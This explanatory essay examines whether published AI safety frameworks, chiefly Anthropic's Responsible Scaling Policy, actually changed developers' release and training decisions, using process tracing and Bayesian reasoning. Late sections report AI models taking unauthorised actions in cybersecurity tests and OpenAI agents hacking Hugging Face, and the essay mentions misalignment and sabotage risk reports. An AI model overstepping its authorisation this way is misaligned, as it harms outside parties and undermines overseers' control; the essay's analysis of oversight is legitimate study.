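# Disclosures and Records That Could Reveal Whether Safety Frameworks Changed AI Developers' Decisions

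## Safety frameworks and what it means for one to change a decision

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The central clauses are if-then commitments. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, the developer promises to screen users' requests, limit who can bypass the screening, and protect the model's files against theft. Most frameworks cover catastrophic harms from frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

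METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, but fewer have published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve companies that had: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, March 2026) gave the same total. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Anthropic has a separate document for that law, so its RSP remains voluntary.

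Anthropic says its framework made it do things it would otherwise have done later or less well. Williams and Freund have come to view the current version fairly favourably, but they had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep the old version's most demanding promise, which was to pause. Most of the evidence that could settle such disagreements is held by the companies.

### One threshold and its safeguards

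A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

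For models past that line, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen what users type and what the model answers, though trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can get exemptions. Anthropic's own testers and outsiders working for rewards keep looking for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model.

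OpenAI's framework has a similar threshold, called "High", for a model that gives a novice meaningful help creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's version depends on whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

Deciding whether a model has crossed such a line takes judgment. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy, that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases, but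 a less cautious company could decide from the same results that they weren't needed.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company will do next. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead only when the case for it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the danger.

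The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

Other companies divide the work differently. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm. All twelve frameworks include some provision on accountability. But where a chief executive weighs both the commercial case and the safety case for a release, an outsider who sees only the final decision cannot tell how much the framework contributed to it.

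### Compliance, adequacy and effect

Arguments about frameworks often conflate three questions: whether the developer did what its framework called for (compliance), whether the safeguards and the framework were good enough for the risk (adequacy), and whether the developer would have decided differently without the framework (effect).

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late. This information about compliance doesn't show whether the evaluations were any good, or whether the company would have run them without a policy.

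METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is mainly about adequacy. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR was judging the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, and its review doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if it had no threshold to assess.

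Version 3.4 of the RSP provides for both kinds of check. About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In some circumstances, it must also have outside experts examine its risk assessments, their rigour and any redactions. Neither review has to establish what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

A developer's compliance with its safety framework can be a poor guide to whether the framework changed its decisions. A developer that promises only what it already does will comply perfectly, but the promise will have had no effect. Another might miss half its deadlines and still end up with far better safeguards than it would have built without the deadlines.

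Safety-minded managers write strict frameworks and also make cautious decisions, so the caution might have been there without the framework. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to make a choice "aligned with our mission". If the mission explains those choices, the framework may have added little to them, or it may have been how the mission influenced product teams with launch dates, and his statement doesn't show which.

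The table below sorts actions by whether the framework required them and whether the developer would have taken them anyway. The rows come from published documents, but the columns are provisional judgments because no outsider has observed Anthropic without its framework.

| | Developer would probably have done it anyway | Developer would probably not have done it, or not so soon |
|---|---|---|
| Framework required it | Anthropic compiles the risk information in its Risk Reports, much of which Californian and European rules also call for | Anthropic develops classifiers against biological-weapons requests to meet its ASL-3 standard |
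| Framework did not require it | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models in November 2026 | Anthropic publishes a sabotage risk report on a model it had judged to be below the relevant threshold |

The classifiers are the clearest candidate for a real effect, because Anthropic says it developed them to comply. But some other companies have built similar classifiers. Anthropic counts this as evidence of its influence, though it could equally mean that any large developer would have wanted them by then.

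Williams and Freund noted that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports looks broadly consistent with what companies must supply under Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The framework may still have influenced Anthropic's decision to publish that information in this form.

The pause is harder to classify. Eadicicco (2026) reported it on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Amodei describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary", which suggests that it did not consider itself bound by that requirement.

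The sabotage report is an odder case. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, though it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a formal case about the risks of a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. With the previous model, it had already promised to write such reports whether or not the threshold was crossed. The framework did not require this, but without its threshold there would have been nothing for the model to come close to, so a count of required actions would miss the framework's influence.

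### Ways a framework could matter

The most visible effect would be a release that a framework stopped or delayed. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. But looking only for cancelled launches would understate the influence of a framework that worked well, because a developer that builds its safeguards in time doesn't have to cancel a launch.

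A framework is therefore at least as likely to affect decisions by prompting a developer to prepare early. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for four layers of ASL-3 safeguards, including access controls and real-time classifiers, and said its teams were already building them. It activated the protections in May 2025. The approaching threshold may have prompted Anthropic to start early, but the company could have done the same without a policy if it had foreseen the risk.

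A framework can also change what a developer tests, sometimes for the worse. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. The company later found that this schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive tests and better methods, and it lengthened the interval to six months. This is fairly good evidence that the policy had an effect, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to claim falsely that its own rule had made its testing worse.

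A safety framework could also affect how a company allocates staff and money. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that it hopes will act as a forcing function, making it do work it would otherwise put off. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for one stage of an experimental security project from 15 May to 30 September because it had shifted the people and resources to a broader security effort. Readers can see from this that resources moved and Anthropic's reason for moving them, but not whether a public deadline had any part in the decision.

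One entry directly addresses what would happen without the framework. After finishing a report on how long to keep customer data, Anthropic declined to set a further public goal on the subject because it expected "other internal processes" to supply enough pressure, so by its own account it did not need the framework for that item.

Expensive requirements can also discourage a developer from acknowledging risk. Williams and Freund describe how the old RSP gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. If Anthropic had acted on that incentive, the framework would have changed the company's statements about risk without changing the risk itself.

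### When the framework follows the decision

A developer's decision can also change its framework. A developer that wants to release a model its framework would block can rewrite the framework and then comply with the new text, and a compliance review would find nothing wrong. The dates of revisions are one clue. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated the standard. But a date alone does not reveal a motive, because developers also revise rules when they have learned something.

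Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the largest revision so far, took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Readers took this as a promise to pause if the measures were not ready. The commitment was never quite unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could also revise the policy at any time. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself in advance.

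Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers went ahead, those developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also argued that one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by states has moved to the recommendations.

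In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It maintains the Roadmap and grades its own progress, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and why it considers those dangers justified by the benefits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, bases its analysis of misaligned models on eight numbered claims, so critics can dispute specific claims.

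Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new policy contains no gate that a model must pass before release, and worried that Anthropic would lose the practical ability to pause. Williams and Freund were similarly alarmed at first but came to view the policy more favourably, preferring an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. Outsiders now have more to read when judging whether the policy changed a decision, but they have lost the clearest test, a case in which the policy required a pause and everyone could see whether one followed.

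Four smaller revisions have followed. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest, because Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November dated later than the August Risk Report. Zinner also reports that Anthropic disclosed in its amended prospectus of 10 November that it had determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

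Under version 3.4, that determination calls for ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of AI development, systematic alignment assessments, Risk Reports subject to outside review, and internal testers who find more jailbreaks than participants in Anthropic's public reward programme. It does not by itself call for a pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the security projects and the testing goal as completed by early October, a month before the company declared the threshold met.

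## What a record must contain to show that a framework changed a decision

Evidence that a framework changed a decision has to come from the individual decision, because nobody can rerun a developer's history without its safety framework, and there are too few frameworks for a statistical comparison between companies to reveal much. Political scientists explain single cases with a method called process tracing, in which they look for evidence that would be likely if one explanation were true and unlikely if its rivals were. Here the case might be a delayed release, and the hypothesis is that without a framework, the developer would have released the model on time.

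### Four tests

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence into four tests, building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. A test is necessary if failing it rules out the hypothesis, and sufficient if passing it is enough to accept the hypothesis.

| Test | Is passing necessary? | Is passing sufficient? | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | No | No | Slightly weakens the hypothesis |
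| Hoop | Yes | No | Eliminates it |
| Smoking-gun | No | Yes | Somewhat weakens it |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Eliminates it |

Most of what developers say in public is only weak evidence that a framework changed a decision. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a small group of partners, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June it released a related model, Fable 5, to the public. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn as saying that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". A company that had been waiting for its guardrails would say this, but so might one launching for commercial reasons, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering just over a week earlier.

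The restriction on Mythos Preview is a real example of a failed hoop test. A framework requirement could have blocked the general release only if one applied, but Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing, that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This statement is fairly credible, since Anthropic could have made its policy look effective by crediting it with the decision.

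Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that some sceptics attributed the restriction to a lack of capacity to serve more users, while Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expressed some sympathy for cynics who see such announcements as marketing. Even if Anthropic's account of its motive is right, the decision is evidence of caution, not of a binding framework. The policy may still have had a less direct influence, by making Anthropic's staff quicker to notice the danger.

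A smoking gun would be an email like this one, sent by a head of product before any announcement. She complains that the model is ready and customers are waiting, but the safety officer won't approve the launch because the company hasn't met a particular clause of its framework. That email would be hard to explain if the framework had made no difference. Failing to find one would prove little, because people often settle such arguments in meetings.

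Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Collier notes that a single test rarely does both, but that investigators can combine several. In his example, the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", Holmes eliminates two human suspects in a trainer's death and then builds a case against the horse from weaker clues. An AI developer's equivalent might be a complete release file showing that every other department had approved the launch, lawyers had confirmed that no law prevented it, and the only open item was a framework requirement. If the company launched as soon as it closed that item, few other explanations for the timing would remain.

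These categories are approximate. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, criticised his own earlier use of "necessary" and "sufficient", because an investigator may always have missed a document, misread one or failed to think of the right explanation. The category a clue belongs to can also depend on the investigator's assumptions. In Collier's example, a surgical knife found on the dead trainer is a smoking gun if carrying one is exceptionally unusual, but a straw in the wind if it is only somewhat unusual.

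### Putting numbers on a record

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly a reader favours the hypothesis over a rival before seeing a record, and the posterior odds are how strongly they should favour it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the record if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the rival is true, and when this ratio is 1, the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

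In Bennett's example, a theory starts with a 40% chance of being true. The evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false, a ratio of 4. Finding the evidence raises the theory's probability to 73%, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36%. He calls such evidence a smoking gun, but Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think a ratio of 4 is too weak for that name and suggest about 1,000 for decisive evidence.

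Suppose a developer planned to release a model on 3 March but released it six weeks later. Its framework may have caused the delay, or the model may not have been ready. A reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the framework was responsible, and then sees three records. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Record | Chance of seeing it if the framework caused the delay | Chance if the model wasn't ready | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the framework caused the delay, after this record |
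|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement crediting the framework | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Internal memo, dated before the announcement, naming an unmet clause as the obstacle | 30% | 5% | 6 | 69% |
| Audited override record | 20% | 1% | 20 | 98% |

The press statement adds little evidence because a company with an unfinished model would also want to appear careful. The memo is stronger evidence because its writer was addressing colleagues who knew whether the model was ready. An override record is a dated internal record of a case in which a framework requirement prevailed over a stated business preference. In this example, an outside auditor has checked the record's date and the original launch plan against the company's own systems. Without the audit, the company could have written the record afterwards. If that possibility raised the chance in the third column from 1% to 10%, the ratio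 would fall from 20 to 2, and the reader's final probability would be 82% instead of 98%.

The combined ratio is the product of the three ratios, 180, only if the records are independent. Fairfield and Charman explain that a reader must judge how likely each new record is given the records already counted. Suppose the press office based its statement on the memo, whoever compiled the override record copied the memo, and the auditor checked only that the override record matched the memo. Once the reader has counted the memo, the press statement might have a ratio of 1 and the override record a ratio of 2. The combined ratio would then be 12, and the reader would end at 75%. If the memo wholly determined the other two records, they would add nothing, and the reader would end at 60%.

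Independent weak evidence can add up, however. Separate accounts from five employees, each with a ratio of 1.5, would together raise the reader's probability from 20% to about 65%. The accounts would not raise it that far if all five employees were repeating the company's press statement.

The strength of evidence also depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing a hypothesis with specific alternatives instead of simply with its negation. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other candidate is a stranger, but much weaker if the other candidate is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. In the invented case, suppose the rival explanation is that the company delayed the release to improve its reputation. There would then be perhaps a 90% chance that it would credit its framework in public.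 The ratio for the press statement drops to two thirds, so the statement should lower the reader's confidence in the framework explanation from 20% to 14%.

Methodologists disagree about whether anyone should use explicit numbers in this way. Some argue that the numbers give a false sense of precision, and Fairfield and Charman agree that assigning them involves a good deal of arbitrariness. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to critics of the approach, is more positive about its value. In disputes about safety frameworks, the main benefit is probably that two readers who disagree can find out where. They may have started with different priors, or one may think the company could easily have staged the memo. The rule also shows how much evidence a sceptic needs. Someone who starts at 20% needs a combined ratio of 76 to reach 95%, while someone at 5% needs 361.

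### What a persuasive record contains

A record is more persuasive if it would be unlikely to exist had the framework made no difference. Such a record needs six things, starting with a business plan from before the dispute. Without one, readers can't tell what the developer would otherwise have done. The best plans are ones people relied on for other purposes, such as a revenue forecast for the board or a booking of computing capacity. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, warns that managers may game the indicators used to judge them. If outsiders counted overrides, a manager could propose an unrealistic launch date just so the safety team could overrule it, but would be less likely to sign contracts that depended on that date.

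The record should also quote the framework clause that someone invoked and identify the version in force that day. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that for 64% of the material changes, the developer's account did not tell readers what had changed and in which direction. Developers had also replaced nine files with altered versions without updating the version label. If a memo cites only "the framework", a later reader could therefore miss words that the company has since removed, or rely on words that it added after the decision.

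The record must also show that the developer's plan conflicted with a clause of the framework, since a developer can meet some requirements just by doing what it had already scheduled. It should include who wanted to go ahead, what the clause required instead, and whether anyone asked for an exception.

The record should also give the outcome, including whether the company kept or amended the clause, and how much time, revenue, computing capacity or staff the company gave up. Companies take minor precautions for many reasons, so one that requires a large sacrifice is harder to attribute to something other than the framework. The size of the sacrifice also shows how much the framework mattered, since a one-day delay and a six-month delay both count as overrides.

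Finally, the record must contain a reason to reject the rival explanations. The table lists the main ones and the kind of evidence that would count against each.

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Law | Legal advice from the time that no law required the step by that date |
| Government pressure | Correspondence showing that officials raised the matter only after the decision, or not at all |
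| Reputation | The company kept the decision private, or expected criticism for it |
| Technical delay | Engineers had approved the model, and there was enough computing capacity to serve it |
| Customer demand | Customers were asking for the model on the original date and had not asked for the safeguard |
| Leaders' own caution | The person in charge considered the risk acceptable but followed the clause anyway |

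Legal requirements have become harder to rule out as the reason a developer took a precaution. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A precaution taken in 2024 is therefore more likely to have resulted from a voluntary policy than the same precaution taken now.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out may be that leaders were cautious anyway. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic arranged a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) before giving staff wide access to an early version. It had not done this before. The card gives the outcome and a rough idea of the cost, but it doesn't cite a framework clause or describe an earlier plan that the review replaced. Anthropic's stated reason is concern about the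 model's potential risks, so ordinary caution could easily explain the review.

Evidence against one rival explanation may not weaken the others. Three documents proving that a model was ready on time, for example, would not weaken the explanation that the law caused the delay. Several causes may also have worked together, as Collier acknowledged in a 2019 addendum to his article. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating each mix of causes as a separate hypothesis, for example that a delay was mostly due to the law, mostly due to the framework, or due to both about equally. A developer's records might rule out the first without distinguishing between the other two.

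### Effects that leave no conflict

A framework that works well may produce few override records. If product managers know a year in advance that a capable model will need classifiers and better security, they will put both into the launch plan. The plan will already satisfy the framework by the release meeting, so the safety officer will have no business preference to overrule. Anthropic's early start on its ASL-3 protections may be an example.

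Bennett describes a similar difficulty in evaluating public programmes. People often change their behaviour when they first hear that a programme is coming, so he advises evaluators to consider starting from that moment instead of the official launch. For a safety framework, that means looking at the first drafts of a product plan and the plans the company made before it adopted the relevant clause. If the classifiers appear in the plan only after someone on the safety team has cited the clause, the framework probably had an effect, even though nobody argued about it.

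An early effect should also leave traces outside the launch plan. Collier calls these auxiliary outcomes, meaning side effects that an explanation predicts but that are not part of the main chain of events. In "Silver Blaze", some sheep went lame because the trainer had practised on them the injury he meant to inflict on the horse. At an AI developer, auxiliary outcomes might be hiring requests that cite a capability threshold, or a security budget that managers timed to when they expected a model to reach it. Each is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, but a rival explanation such as customer demand would not predict them.

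Worse, there may be no conflicts because the developer gave in to the incentive that Williams and Freund described, and avoided declaring that a model had crossed a threshold with burdensome requirements. The requirements then never apply, so there is nothing to override. A count of overrides therefore can't distinguish a framework that shaped every plan from one that the company avoided triggering.

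### Cases that companies choose to publish

Even a well-documented case is weaker evidence when the company has picked it. Suppose a developer makes 50 release decisions and its framework affects none of them. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of producing a misleading record as convincing as the audited one above, there is about a 40% chance that at least one such record will exist for the developer to publish. Even if a framework that mattered were certain to produce a convincing record, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the framework ever mattered would be about 2.5, instead of 20.

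Selection can also hide real effects. A company may withhold a strong case because it would reveal product plans or create legal risk, so a lack of published cases is hard to interpret. Bennett adds that routine procedures for keeping and discarding documents can unintentionally bias which ones survive.

One good published case can show that a framework can change a decision, but estimating how often this happens requires records of either every relevant decision from a fixed period or a sample chosen by someone outside the company.

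## Costly safety decisions that developers have announced

Few of the costly safety decisions that AI developers have announced were required by their frameworks. The clearest exception came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

### The ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections switched on for the first time. It said this was a precaution because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule out that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do this.

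The framework in force required that precaution. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), since October 2024 the policy had called for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It could then apply the stronger safeguards or withhold the model.

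The safeguards used computing power and turned away some legitimate requests. An early research version of the classifiers, which Anthropic described in January 2025, increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24% and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic did not identify any launch that the work had delayed, so the length of any delay is unknown.

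Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard. The old text did not require Anthropic to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new text extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that its biological-weapons scenarios involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. Sceptics may see the amendment as Anthropic weakening a requirement just before it had to meet it. The amendment is also some evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic, because a company that ignored its own policy would not have needed to change it.

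Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. This did not necessarily violate the policy, which allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the full safeguards for internal use and sufficiently trusted users.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are the best public case of a safety framework changing a developer's decision, because the framework already had a clause that applied and the company acted on it. Anthropic's leaders might have built the same protections without a policy, however, and OpenAI introduced similar ones two months later. Karnofsky's inside account of the ASL-3 work is relevant to whether the policy made the difference.

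### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, giving up general sales in the meantime. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that Amodei later put the delay at four months. Anthropic released Fable 5, the related model, to the public only about two months after the April announcement, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date or to a different release. Without an original launch date, outsiders can't check the figure.

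Anthropic's statement that its policy did not require the restriction fits the text of the policy. Version 3.4 has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers hacking, and the changelog doesn't list the removal of a hacking threshold since April. OpenAI's framework does have a cybersecurity threshold, so the same model could have triggered formal requirements under that framework.

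Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had issued version 3.1, which clarified that the company might consider pausing development or deployment even when none of its specific commitments applied. The restriction was consistent with that clause, but a general release would have been too, so the rival explanations discussed earlier remain possible. Separately, the timing of Anthropic's risk analysis for Mythos is disputed.

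### Model 2, August 2026

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described it as "heavily used" by Anthropic's staff to write software and generate training data. Anthropic considered it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for much of its internal work, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

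Anthropic may have given up sales by not releasing Model 2, but it still used the model in its own research. SiliconANGLE did not report a reason for the decision. Safety concerns may have played a part, since Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the same Risk Report. But Model 2 may also have been too expensive to serve for the improvement it offered, or an intermediate step toward a later product. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep competitors from learning from the model's answers.

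Version 3.4 did not clearly bar Anthropic from releasing Model 2 if it maintained its protections and published its risk analysis. The policy may therefore not have affected what Anthropic released, but it may be why outsiders know about the model. Risk Reports must cover internal models that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

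### Pauses after the hacking incidents of summer 2026

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, who had to meet security criteria before returning. Product teams stopped developing new features.

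OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also slowed the release of some models.

The sacrifices here are more specific than in most announcements. But the incidents are enough to explain the pauses, and a company with no framework would probably also have stopped to fix its test environments after its agents broke into someone else's systems. Anthropic had previously argued that it would not immediately need to pause as long as its guardrails were followed.

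### Anthropic's announcements of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He also said that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models and limited the internal use of one model, and that it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models for some research. Press coverage sometimes confused the pretraining delay with the pause in releases. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treated the six weeks as a delay to a release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that Anthropic's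 existing models remained available.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei added that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

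**Whether the RSP required the delay.** Amodei does not cite the RSP in the passage announcing the delay. He describes the company's actions as first steps towards "voluntarily following this framework", by which he means his own outline for federal legislation, not the RSP.

Version 3.4 of the RSP commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is the clear lead described earlier, in which Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automated AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

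Anthropic arguably met part of the first condition when it declared that it had reached the threshold. But Amodei wrote in his essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is unlikely that there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. After the Hugging Face attack, strong evidence that every competitor had catastrophic risk under control is just as unlikely. The RSP therefore probably did not require the delay.

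Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases can't explain the delay either, because the company could have considered a pause and decided against it.

The framework could have influenced the delay indirectly. Amodei said the purposes of the delay were security and alignment, and the threshold for automated research calls for work on both, though Anthropic had already marked the security projects as complete. The RSP's industry-wide recommendations at this threshold are much more demanding. They include protection against theft by states and a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into a model, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic says it uses these recommendations to plan its safeguards. A memo from before the delay in which staff cited them as the reason to wait would greatly strengthen the case that the framework influenced the decision.

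**How much Anthropic gave up.** Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this effect. The figure is presumably so low because Anthropic is continuing its other research and can use the time to improve its methods and existing models.

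The estimate concerns dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't measure how much revenue Anthropic will lose. Anthropic could lose customers by releasing a product six weeks late even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The estimate still weakens the argument that only a serious commitment could explain so large a sacrifice.

The staff transfers may matter more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It would be odd for Anthropic to move this many people just to make a scheduling gap look like caution.

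One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Amodei's account implies that Anthropic had a plan for November, but the company hasn't published it. A dated booking of computing capacity for a November run would resolve the first commenter's question.

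Anthropic also had reasons to care about its reputation. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Its shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before the essay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that they closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about motive, because share prices move for many reasons, but it does mean that the announcement was not obviously costly to shareholders.

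Politics may also have been a factor, since Amodei was using the essay to argue for legislation and a new Congress was due in January. The delay may have been less of a competitive disadvantage if, as another commenter noted, OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by about as much that autumn.

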